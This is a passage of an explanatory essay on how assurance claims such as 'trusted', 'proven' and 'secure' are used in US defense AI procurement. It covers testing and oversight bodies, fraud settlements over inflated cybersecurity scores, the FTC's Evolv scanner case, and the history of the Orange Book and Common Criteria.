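# Assurance language as marketing in defense AI contracting, and its effect on real risk

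## How the US military buys, tests and audits software

Companies that sell software to the US military, and the officials who buy it, often describe it as "trusted", "assured", "proven" or "responsible". Each of these descriptions is an assurance claim, a statement that a system is safe, secure, reliable or otherwise fit to rely on. The people who hear such claims have to decide whether to buy a system, connect it to a network or act on its output, and few of them can test it themselves. The buyer is the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The department employs its own testers and has an independent test office, and auditors who work for Congress review its programs. Their reports provide much of the public evidence for checking a supplier's claims against its product.

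### The basic terms

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property in stated conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the department's AI office and two research organizations, defines it almost identically, as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Assurance therefore does not cover use outside that scope.

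Suppose a company offers software that finds vehicles in drone video. The specification requires it to find at least 90 percent of the vehicles in daylight footage and to raise no more than one false alarm a minute. Verification is checking that the system meets this specification. Testers run the software on footage in which people have already marked every vehicle, then count the vehicles it finds and the false alarms it raises. Validation is checking that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions. An analyst may need to find trucks at dusk, under netting, over a video link that drops frames. The software can pass verification and still fail validation, because the specification covers only daylight footage. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of the system satisfies a written specification. The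 proof covers only that model and that specification.

An assurance case is a written argument that links an assurance claim to its evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the detector, the argument would have to show that the test footage resembles what the unit will see, that people marked the vehicles correctly, and that the company delivered the same software the testers ran. Test logs and sampling records would support each step. Writing out the argument lets a skeptical reader find the weak step. For example, if all the footage came from one desert range, the case fails for a unit in a forest, however good the count was.

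### From requirement to fielding

A purchase begins with a requirement, a military service's statement of what it needs. (The department replaced its joint process for approving requirements in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.) Companies then bid, and at this stage nearly all the evidence about the product comes from the bidder, who wants to win. The government's program office is hardly neutral either, since it needs a plan that looks quick and affordable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that weapon programs regularly start from unrealistic business cases, including "optimistic assumptions by the acquisition community" about how the system will do in tests.

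The winner, or several competitors, may next build a prototype, a version made for trial. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from a committee of outside advisers to the department, lists questions officials should ask about such a trial, including who performed the tests, how the test environment differed from the operational one and what problems came up. When a supplier stages a demonstration on its own site with its own operators, the testers are not independent and the setting is unlike the one where the military would use the system.

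Two kinds of formal testing follow. In developmental testing, usually during design, contractors and government testers check whether the system meets its technical requirements. Operational testing, normally run by a test agency within the service, checks whether typical military users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions. The Defense Science Board matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation. It also describes how a system can meet its specification but disappoint its users, because officials fix the requirements early and adversaries change what they do in the years that may pass before the operational test.

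Software also needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's decision to accept the security risk of running it on a military network. The security evidence covers how the developers configured the system, what weaknesses assessors found and which of them remain. An authorization for the vehicle detector would not show how many vehicles it finds. The order of the steps varies because testers often need a temporary authorization before they can connect a system to a live network. After these decisions, the service fields the system, which means issuing it to units.

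Even government testers are not fully independent of the program, because the service that wants the system also employs the agency that tests it. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, made this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, describing the reports of the Pentagon's independent test office as a counterpoint to the services' own account of how their programs are going.

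### The test office and the auditors

That office is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had embarrassing test failures, according to the advocacy group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense. The same law limits the Director's role in developmental testing to giving advice.

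The office's main power is over major programs, which according to the Defense Science Board are those that cost more than $525 million for research and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production, the small first batch, until it has completed its initial operational test. DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing before the test begins. Afterwards, it reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are "effective and suitable for combat". The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in roles the department plans for them to fill in combat. Computer modeling alone does not count as an operational test.

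These rules have limits. The law requires DOT&E's report before the production decision, but it does not require the report to be favorable. It also provides for cases where the department puts a system into use before that decision, and the Director must then report "as soon as practicable". A software product that costs less than the thresholds falls outside the rule unless the Director designates it as a major program. Much of the office's other oversight depends on a list of programs that it keeps itself. That list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

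GAO is the audit, evaluation and investigative arm of Congress. Its staff mostly read program documents, analyze the department's data and interview officials, and do not test weapons or software themselves. An audit can show that a program skipped a test or that officials lacked evidence for a decision, which a test report on a single system may not show. GAO can recommend changes but cannot compel them. Its 2025 report on testing made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

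### The faster routes

The military's ordinary acquisition process is slow. GAO reported that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The Defense Department has therefore created faster processes, and it buys much new software through them.

The best known is the middle tier of acquisition, which the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) sets up for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Each effort must take less than five years, and a finished prototype can pass directly into operations. Riel and Shepherd (2025), in *The Middle Tier of Acquisition Is Growing Up!*, note that Congress exempted these programs from the usual joint requirements process and asked only for "approved requirements". The Army started eight such programs, expecting that building a prototype would help it work out the requirement.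 That is reasonable engineering, but it gives early testers a less settled specification to verify the prototype against.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the governing instruction, requires a test strategy before a program formally enters the middle-tier route. But the program can avoid the legal bar on full production before an operational test, because that bar covers major programs and GAO classes middle-tier programs as non-major. A middle-tier product can therefore reach units with only the operational testing that its own tailored strategy calls for, and DOT&E approves that strategy only if the product is on its oversight list. The Defense Science Board found that compressed schedules were already leading programs to take significant risks with testing, and that problems then surfaced late, when engineers put the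 parts together.

Two other routes change when the evidence arrives. For urgent needs, which the department aims to meet within two years, the test strategy includes an assessment after deployment, so some findings come after troops have started using the system. The software route requires new capabilities at least once a year, and some teams deliver far more often. Kessel Run, which writes software used in the Air Force's air operations centers, told the Defense Science Board in December 2021 that it delivered an update every 3.3 hours on average across its applications. The work is not safety-critical, and the team routinely accepted the risk of releasing software before formally completing developmental and operational testing. It could do so partly because it held a continuous authority to operate, which meant that officials had certified the environment in which it builds and runs software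 rather than each application.

An other transaction agreement is a form of contract that can be used with any of these routes. It lets the department pay for research, prototypes and follow-on production outside most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts, which attracts companies that have never sold to the military. Using one does not in itself exempt a major program from any test the law requires. But for a smaller product, the department and the supplier largely negotiate what the supplier must demonstrate and to whom.

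### Why learned components strain testing

These practices were developed for software that people write line by line. In machine learning, developers instead produce a procedure by repeatedly adjusting a model to reduce its errors on many examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI built from hand-written rules as "just software", which standard methods can test. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components.

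One problem is that testers have no complete specification to check the model against. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a vehicle looks like from above, which is why developers use machine learning. A specification can set a target score, such as 90 percent, but it cannot define what the software should do with every image. Reading the model's parameters does not help much, because there may be hundreds of millions of them and, unlike the lines of an ordinary program, they usually have no plain meaning.

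Testers have to rely on samples, which are informative only about the conditions they came from. Suppose the detector finds 900 of 1,000 marked vehicles. If the vehicles are independent examples, the estimated range for the true detection rate is about 88 to 92 percent, but only for footage like the test footage. Testing another thousand vehicles in the same desert would narrow that range without showing how well the detector works in a forest. An adversary can also search for failures deliberately. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a security team may check an application for familiar flaws but never try a slightly altered image that makes the model misclassify its contents, so that each specialist review passes and the weakness remains.

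The Department of Defense's main answer is to control the data. Under its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, testers keep an independent test set that developers never see and that includes examples unlike those in the training data. The manual also shows how easily vocabulary can mislead a buyer. In machine learning, a "validation" dataset is one that developers use to tune the model, drawn from the same population as the training data. A company that advertises high validation accuracy may therefore be reporting something very different from what testers mean by validation.

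The remaining difficulty is that updating a model by retraining it can change its behavior anywhere, whereas a programmer who fixes one function in ordinary code can often show that the rest is unchanged. The Department of Defense manual also warns that repeated training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Test results therefore go out of date quickly, and the manual extends testing past deployment. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, because the department judged its test procedures for that technology too immature.

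### Six questions, and two kinds of risk

An assurance claim becomes checkable once it answers six questions. Here is how the supplier of the invented detector might answer them.

| Question | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Which property? | Finds at least 90 percent of vehicles, with at most one false alarm a minute |
| Which version? | Release 2.1, including the model trained in March |
| In what conditions? | Daylight, open ground, one named camera, below 3,000 meters |
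| On what evidence? | 1,000 marked vehicles in footage withheld from the developer |
| Checked by whom? | The service's operational test agency, without the company's staff |
| When? | May, with no update since |

A buyer can't answer any of those questions from the phrase "proven, mission-ready AI." The phrase may be true, but no test result could contradict it, so a buyer learns little from it. With a precise claim, the buyer can also tell when it has expired. If the company retrains the model in June, the May test result describes a product that the unit no longer has.

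A claim can be true and precise without showing how dangerous the system is. Real risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in use, close to the definition Kapusta and colleagues take from the military's system-safety standard. This risk depends on the job as much as on the software. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten does little damage when planners use it to estimate traffic on a supply road. If a targeting team uses it to confirm that no civilian cars are near a strike, the same miss rate can kill people.

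Perceived risk is what the people who buy, approve or use the system believe about that likelihood and severity. It can change independently of real risk. A hidden flaw raises the real risk without changing anyone's opinion, and a new label can lower the perceived risk without any change to the code. Kapusta and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions, perhaps unintentionally. They define "assurance" as the grounds for confidence, but "assured" as a state in which the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence and have accepted the case put to them. By these definitions, a system can be "assured" even when the grounds for confidence are missing.

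## Assurance words in bids, contracts and the press, and when they are binding

A company can call its software "secure" on a website, in a bid and in a signed certificate. If the software turns out not to be secure, the law treats those three statements very differently, depending on how specific the company was, what it hoped to obtain and who relied on the statement. A buyer weighing an assurance claim therefore needs to know where the company made it and whether any test supports it.

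### From slogan to certification

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that goes by MORSE, tests AI for the military and has made several kinds of public claims. The weakest are slogans. When the Army signed a contract with MORSE in May 2024 for data and software engineering at its test command, the company announced that it would deliver its "cutting-edge" AI, a phrase too vague to test. The federal contracting website OrangeSlices AI carried the announcement in *MORSE Corp Wins $67M IDIQ*. Buyers also use slogans. In its notice of an earlier award to MORSE, reprinted by SAM Daily (2022), the Army described the work as "advanced test and evaluation for the exponential pace" of progress in AI.

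A factual statement is one that somebody could check. Nigel Mathes, MORSE's chief technology officer for AI, made several in *MORSE Corp Overview*, a short pitch to the intelligence agencies' research arm. He said the company had more than 150 staff, 90% of them technical. The slides also list "Multimodal AI Testing and Evaluation" as a capability. A buyer could ask for past test reports to confirm that MORSE does this work, but the phrase sets no standard for how well MORSE must do it.

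A bid representation is a factual statement that a company makes to win a contract. The clearest defense example is a cybersecurity score. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must score their own networks against 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each control it lacks, so the lowest possible score is -203. In December 2020 the Georgia Institute of Technology and its contracting arm reported a score of 98. The government later alleged that submitting a score was a condition of winning Georgia Tech's contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

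A contract requirement obliges the supplier to do or deliver something. Since 2013, defense rules have required contractors to provide "adequate security" for sensitive information on their systems, as the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) against Georgia Tech explains. "Adequate" is enforceable here because the contract ties it to the NIST list; on its own, the word is about as vague as "cutting-edge". Contract terms can also bind the buyer, as when an AI lab limits how the military may use its models.

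A warranty is a promise about the delivered product that entitles the buyer to a remedy, such as repair or replacement, if the promise is broken. Under the long-standing federal clause for commercial purchases, the supplier warrants that the goods are fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. For an AI product, this warranty protects the buyer only to the extent that the contract describes that purpose in testable terms.

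In a certification, the most formal kind of claim, someone with authority to speak for the company declares that it has met a requirement. Because a certification describes what the company has already done, rather than committing it to future conduct as a contract requirement does, it can be false on the day someone signs it. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor to the Navy, allegedly certified its compliance with the cybersecurity rules and reported a perfect score of 110, according to the law firm commentary Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

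The cybersecurity scores describe the contractors' own computer networks. They do not describe any prototype or fielded system that those contractors supply.

### One announcement, several readers

When a supplier calls its product "secure", the word is useful to several kinds of reader. A contracting officer can cite it to defend a choice to an auditor or a losing bidder. A legislator can repeat it in a budget debate without having read a test report. Reporters on deadline can use it when they need a short description.

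Investors may read assurance language as a forecast of sales and of legal trouble avoided. They have good reason to check the claims behind it, because liability can pass to a buyer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a cybersecurity settlement in which a company that bought a contractor's security business became the "successor in liability".

MORSE's 2024 announcement shows how qualifications get left out before a claim reaches the reader. The company wrote that the Army had awarded it a firm-fixed-price contract of $66,676,574, which would allow the Army to "significantly enhance" its testing. OrangeSlices AI reported in its headline that MORSE had won $67 million "to Modernize" the Army's data and software engineering. According to the award record, which the site printed above the announcement, this was an indefinite-quantity contract, under which the Army orders work as it needs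 it. The record also shows that the Army committed no money at signing and that there was one bidder.

A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably think that MORSE had won $67 million of work over its rivals. The headline also presented the company's forecast of better testing as the purpose of the contract. To its credit, the site printed the record, and the example concerns money more than safety. But readers could still get a stronger impression than the record supports without anyone stating anything false.

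### Puffery and misrepresentation

Puffery is sales talk too vague for the law to treat as a statement of fact. A customer may cancel a contract they signed because of a material misrepresentation, which is a false statement of fact important enough to affect their decision. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that rule "axiomatic".

In 2024 a court ruled on which assurances by SolarWinds, a Texas software company, could be grounds for a lawsuit. Government agencies and businesses were using its network-management product, Orion, when Russian intelligence officers compromised it in an attack that the company disclosed in December 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, alleging that they had misled investors about known weaknesses. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*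 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) describes how Judge Paul Engelmayer sorted the company's statements at an early stage of the case, when a court assumes that the allegations are true.

The judge dismissed the claims about SolarWinds's press releases, blog posts and podcasts. In one release, the company said it was committed "to high security standards" (McDermott Will & Emery, *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*). Elsewhere it said that it "makes sure everything is backed by sound security processes, procedures, and standards" (Cleary Gottlieb, *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO*). The judge found that none of these statements described the company's practices in enough detail for a reasonable investor to rely on them.

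The judge let the claims about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website go ahead. The statement described the company's password rules and its strict limits on employees' network access. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds in fact gave out administrative access almost indiscriminately, and that the password to one server, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. The judge rejected that defense because false statements on a public website can support a securities fraud claim. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

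Because of this distinction between vague and specific claims, a company risks a lawsuit if it publishes its access rules and then breaks them, but risks very little by advertising "high security standards." Downes and colleagues, whose law firm had filed a brief supporting part of SolarWinds's position, advise companies to review the accuracy of public statements outside their securities filings. A company might respond to that advice by correcting a specific claim or by replacing it with a vague one.

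### The False Claims Act

When the customer is the federal government, the strongest remedy is usually the False Claims Act. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of $13,946 to $27,894 (2024 figures) for each violation. Whistleblowers may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

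The government first has to prove falsity. An invoice with correct figures can still be false if the company had not met the requirements of the contract it was billing under. Most slogans fail this test because they contain nothing that could be false.

The second element is knowledge, which a company meets if it knew the truth or acted in "deliberate ignorance" or "reckless disregard" of it. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. An executive who approves a security score without looking at the network may therefore meet this standard even if nobody mentioned the gaps.

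The last is materiality, which means that the falsehood had "a natural tendency to influence" payment or could have influenced it. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court held that labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If officials knew that a supplier was breaking a rule and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material, so a department that tolerates missed requirements can weaken its own later case.

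Three Justice Department settlements show how these elements apply to defense contractors. The department announced its settlement with MORSE in March 2025 (*Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*). It settled with Georgia Tech's contracting arm that September and announced its settlement with LOGZONE in June 2026 (*Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*).

| Contractor | Score reported | Result of a check | How the case began | Payment |
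|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSE | 104 | -142, from a consultant | Whistleblower | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech | 98 | Allegedly no score for the lab concerned | Two whistleblowers | $875,000 |
| LOGZONE | 110 (alleged) | -170, from a government assessment | Government assessment | $507,144 |

The Georgia Tech case concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Air Force and for DARPA, the military's advanced research agency. The government alleged that the lab ran no antivirus software until December 2021 and had no security plan until at least February 2020. It also alleged that the score of 98, which supposedly covered the whole campus, was for a "fictitious" environment. No campus-wide system existed, and the lab had never calculated a score of its own. Even a correctly calculated score would have misled the department, which would have read it as covering networks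 that nobody had assessed.

The Justice Department relied on internal warnings to show knowledge. A former manager of the contracting arm had warned that the Defense Department would mistake the figure for an overall score, and that reporting it would be "misleading". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a 2019 email in which the lab's director called antivirus software "a nonstarter". As for motive, the former manager told investigators that the university's leaders "wanted the money".

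Georgia Tech disputed all this. It moved to dismiss the case in October 2024, arguing that the security rules did not apply to its contracts, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech settles cybersecurity whistleblower suit for $875k*. After settling, it told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" (*Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025). In the Justice Department's settlement agreement, Georgia Tech's contracting arm admits no liability, and the government does not concede that its claims were unfounded.

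MORSE, by contrast, accepted responsibility for a list of facts. In January 2021 it had reported a score of 104, which under the scoring rules means it lacked at most six controls. The consultant's score of -142 means more than 50 were missing. MORSE learned of that result in July 2022 and corrected its entry in the department's system eleven months later, after the government had subpoenaed it.

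During those eleven months, on August 26, 2022, the Army awarded MORSE $44.9 million for the AI testing work with the "exponential pace" description. Defense News' *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's AI center had also chosen MORSE earlier that year as one of several suppliers under a $249 million agreement for testing and evaluation. So a company the military hired to check other suppliers' AI was overstating the security of its own network. The Justice Department did not name the contracts in its case, and the August award may not have been among them. The poor security score bears on whether MORSE could protect the military data and test results in its care, but it is not evidence that the company tests AI badly.

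The case against LOGZONE began with an assessment by the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' performance, rather than with an insider. The agency gave the company a score of -170. The government alleged that LOGZONE had lacked required controls on two Navy contracts from May 2021 to March 2025. The settlement includes no finding of liability.

These cases establish less law than readers might assume from the headlines. The Georgia Tech suit was the first the government litigated under its cyber-fraud initiative, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against Georgia Institute of Technology*, and it ended before trial. The two contracts were worth about $31.2 million, and Mondaq puts the possible damages and penalties at more than $90 million. Georgia Tech's contracting arm paid less than 3 percent of the contracts' value. The Justice Department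 did not report in any of the three settlement announcements that an intruder had used the gaps to steal data. The three cases also don't show how many other contractors' scores are wrong, since two depended on an insider coming forward.

### The Evolv case and the 2026 inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices even when no one has made a false claim for government money. Its 2024 case against Evolv Technologies concerned the Evolv Express, a civilian weapons scanner used in more than 800 schools. The company advertised "proven artificial intelligence", according to the legal research service DataGuidance. Its chief executive said in 2021 that it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported.

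The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The company had marketed the scanners partly as a way to save labor, but frequent false alarms require more staff to search bags.

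Evolv also cited a test by a University of Southern Mississippi sports-security center that it called "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. NBC Chicago compared two versions of the results. In the 25-page report that Evolv released, the scanner did fairly well. A 52-page version, which Evolv withheld, showed that the scanner had detected 58 percent of knives and missed two very small handguns on two passes. The longer report became public only because someone released it by mistake to IPVM, a security research firm.

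In MORSE's announcement, the qualifications weakened between the award record and the headline. In this case, they were already missing from the published report when reporters first saw it, and journalists helped to restore them. Even a careful reader of the 25-page version could not have found the knife results in it.

Under the FTC's settlement, Evolv may not misrepresent its scanners' accuracy or its test results, and certain schools could cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* records that Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evolv paid no money back. Ferguson, then one of five commissioners, explained that the provision the FTC used allows orders about future conduct but not the recovery of money.

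The FTC therefore had a weaker remedy than the False Claims Act provides, but an easier case to make, because it could challenge Evolv's performance claims as "unsubstantiated" as well as false. This pressures advertisers to have evidence before making a claim. A military buyer that wants the same protection generally has to write it into the contract.

In 2026 the FTC turned its attention to companies that make general-purpose AI models. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible safety risks in their products. Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about potential consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News).

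*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. With both sets of records, investigators could compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew at the time. On October 26 the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The inquiry is still gathering evidence, and receiving a subpoena does not mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing.

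### Whether expert buyers see through the slogans

Suppliers can reasonably defend words like "proven" by arguing that the Department of Defense employs engineers, testers and contract lawyers who expect such claims in every brochure and ignore them. If so, the slogans do not change what the military buys. The puffery rule rests on a similar idea about what a reasonable reader ignores.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, gives some evidence on whether the expertise is there. The auditors studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military:

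- Maven, a fielded system that picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess.
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that was in use across the department.
- Cyclops, a targeting aid for the XM-30 combat vehicle, which the Army has not yet fielded.
- Project Linchpin, an Army program for shared AI infrastructure and testing services.

GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is.

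Some agencies have bought products with AI features they did not request. The General Services Administration acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that was not in the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought medical software with AI features it had not specified. Such offers can bring in new technology quickly, but if nobody has stated a need, testers have no specification to check the product against, and the supplier's description may be the fullest one available. GAO warned that buying this way without AI-specific contract terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability. Its two examples were civilian, so they are weak evidence about military practice.

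Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Defense, reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set effective criteria for choosing among bidders. Buyers in that position can distrust a bidder's slogan and still have little else to judge the bid by.

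Testing was difficult even for specialists. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a planning tool quickly, then found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. White House guidance from April 2025 recommends that independent evaluations use data the vendor cannot see. It also encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract, but an agency in a hurry can still skip that test.

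Maven is the clearest military case. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries the program needed. If a requirement is not written down, a supplier cannot breach it, so the government may have no remedy even when a product falls seriously short of what the supplier promised. The program has since added performance measures to its follow-on contracts.

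Other evidence in the review suggests that some government buyers have the expertise to judge products on more than sales claims. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Army officials rejected a proposal to license AI for the XM-30 at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost.

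GAO found that the expertise on which the suppliers' defense depends is often scarce, and that agencies do little to pass it on. It did not examine whether a slogan had changed any purchase, so its findings neither confirm nor refute that defense. None of the four agencies required officials to record lessons from AI purchases. FEMA staff noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, but they did not document their feedback to the vendor. FEMA kept the vendor for another year before retiring the system. The Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

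The cybersecurity settlements point to another weakness in the defense, because a buyer who ignores every adjective in a bid can still rely on a number that nobody has checked. MORSE and LOGZONE gave the military scores on a published scale, which are more precise than a slogan. MORSE's false score stood for more than two years, and LOGZONE allegedly lacked required controls for nearly four.

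## "Trusted" and "secure"

MORSE and LOGZONE reported scores for their own networks. When suppliers describe the products they sell, they more often use the words "trusted" and "secure". Both words had precise meanings in military computing decades ago, and a buyer who knows those meanings can better judge what a certificate or an official approval is worth.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules on who may read or change which data. On a shared computer, the program that checks passwords is trusted, because if it fails, a stranger can open everyone's files. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail this way. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* illustrates the difference with a trusted but untrustworthy employee of an intelligence agency, who sells secret encryption keys to a foreign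 diplomat.

Engineers try to keep trusted components few and small, since each one is another place where the system can fail. Advertisers use "trusted" as praise. "Trusted by the Army" suggests that the Army examined a product and found it sound, but it may mean only that the Army depends on it. In June 2026 Palantir, a data-analytics company, called itself a "trusted technology partner" on the Army's new command network. Palantir's Foundry software is the network's cloud data layer, so a failure there could expose or corrupt the information commanders see. The description is therefore correct in the engineering sense, but it is not evidence that Foundry is trustworthy.

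### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The Department of Defense tried to tie the word "trusted" to evidence with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first issued in 1983 and nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover. The criteria defined ranked security classes, and government evaluators examined commercial products and assigned each one to a class.

| Class | What it requires |
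|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files |
| C2 | Each user logs in individually, and the system records who did what |
| B1 | The system labels data, for example as Secret, and enforces the labels whatever the data's owner wants |
| B2 | The design follows a formal model of the policy, and the developers have searched for hidden ways to leak data |
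| B3 | The trusted part is small and simple enough to analyze and test thoroughly |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof about the design |

A1 requires no security features beyond those of B3, so a buyer who paid more for an A1 product was paying for stronger evidence that those features worked. Few suppliers went as far as A1. A 1987 federal policy required agencies to bring shared systems with sensitive information up to C2 within five years, which gave companies a commercial reason to reach C2 and stop there. Evaluations were also so slow that a supplier often had a newer version on sale before the evaluators finished with the old one.

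In the late 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries replaced their separate schemes with the Common Criteria, an international standard. The supplier writes a "security target" that states what the product protects, against which threats and in which configuration. The target can follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. A laboratory then checks the product against the target. The supplier usually pays the laboratory, which a government body supervises.

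The standard's seven evaluation assurance levels describe how thoroughly a laboratory evaluated the product. At level 1, the laboratory mostly tests the product's functions against the documentation. At level 4, it also studies the design and part of the source code, and level 7 requires formal methods. A product can reach a high level without having strong security features, because a laboratory can check modest requirements very thoroughly.

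Windows 2000, a commercial operating system that the military also used, shows how much a certificate's meaning depends on what was evaluated. In October 2002 Microsoft announced that the product had earned level 4, with an addition for how the company handles flaws. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, if administrators set it up as the evaluators had. It did not cover the applications running on it.

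The requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the National Security Agency had published in 1999 and modeled on the Orange Book's C2. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers careless or casual attempts to get in, but expressly not attacks by determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that every computer the system communicates with is under the same management, which rules out the open internet.

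In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that let an attacker without an account take control of a computer remotely. The certified version of Windows contained that flaw, but the certificate was still accurate because the certification didn't cover such attackers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but a customer who installed it had a safer computer that no longer exactly matched the certified configuration.

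Buyers who saw only the label "Common Criteria certified" had to read the profile to learn any of this. The American scheme has since largely dropped the numbered levels and now checks products against a detailed profile for each product type, so buyers have even more reason to read the profile.

### What an authorization to operate records

Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, which describes a product, an authorization to operate concerns one system in the place where people will use it. Under the NIST process that the Department of Defense follows, the authorizing official receives a security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. By signing, the official agrees to "explicitly accept the risk" that remains. If commanders need the system badly enough, the official may sign before serious weaknesses are fixed, and can attach conditions or an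 expiry date.

An authorization therefore means that an accountable person looked at some evidence and took responsibility for a decision. That has value, but a supplier who advertises it as proof of security presents a decision about risk as a measurement of it. One official could approve a system that another would not, depending on how urgently each one's commander wanted it.

The scope of an authorization can also mislead. In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, extended an existing authorization for Palantir's cloud service to hardware on customers' own premises and in the field, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*. The commercial service is already fielded and is authorized to hold data up to the Secret level. Agencies can reuse the same evidence instead of repeating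 the review. But this kind of authorization is provisional and covers the supplier's platform. An organization that builds a system on the platform still has to decide whether to accept the risk of the whole system, including any applications from other companies.

### Why program officials believed their weapons were secure

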